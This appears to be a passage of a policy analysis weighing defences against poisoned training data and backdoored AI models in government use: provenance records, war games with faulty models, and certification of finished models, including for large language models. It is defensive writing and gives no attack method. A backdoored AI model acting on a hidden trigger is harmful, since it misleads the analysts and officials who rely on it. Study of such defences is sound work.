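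Hershkovitz, writing for INSS, starts from the organisations that use AI. He wants agencies to require records and integrity checks when developers create datasets and models, not just when they deploy them. This would help investigators trace poisoned data. But a ministry has little power over the volunteers and foreign companies that produce many public datasets, so it would have to impose the requirement on its own suppliers.

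He also recommends war games that test how analysts behave when an AI system gives plausible but unreliable answers, and procedures for working when officials can't be sure a model is sound. These measures could limit the damage from a backdoor that every test had missed, and would do so more directly than any other proposal, but they would not detect one. They are cheap, since a unit can rehearse with a deliberately faulty model.

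The TrojAI paper by Reese and colleagues focuses on the finished model. It recommends that organisations have a dedicated team or certification body test models before critical use, supported by filters, continuous monitoring and checks on data sources. A shared certification body would spare each ministry from hiring its own specialists and could test a widely used base model once for all of them.

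Certification is the measure most likely to reassure buyers without detecting anything, especially for large language models, where detection remains unsolved. A certificate should therefore identify the tested file by its hash, list the attacks the tests could have found, and expire when the supplier changes the model. Buyers who treat it as proof that a model is clean might drop the monitoring and human checks that could catch what the certifier missed.
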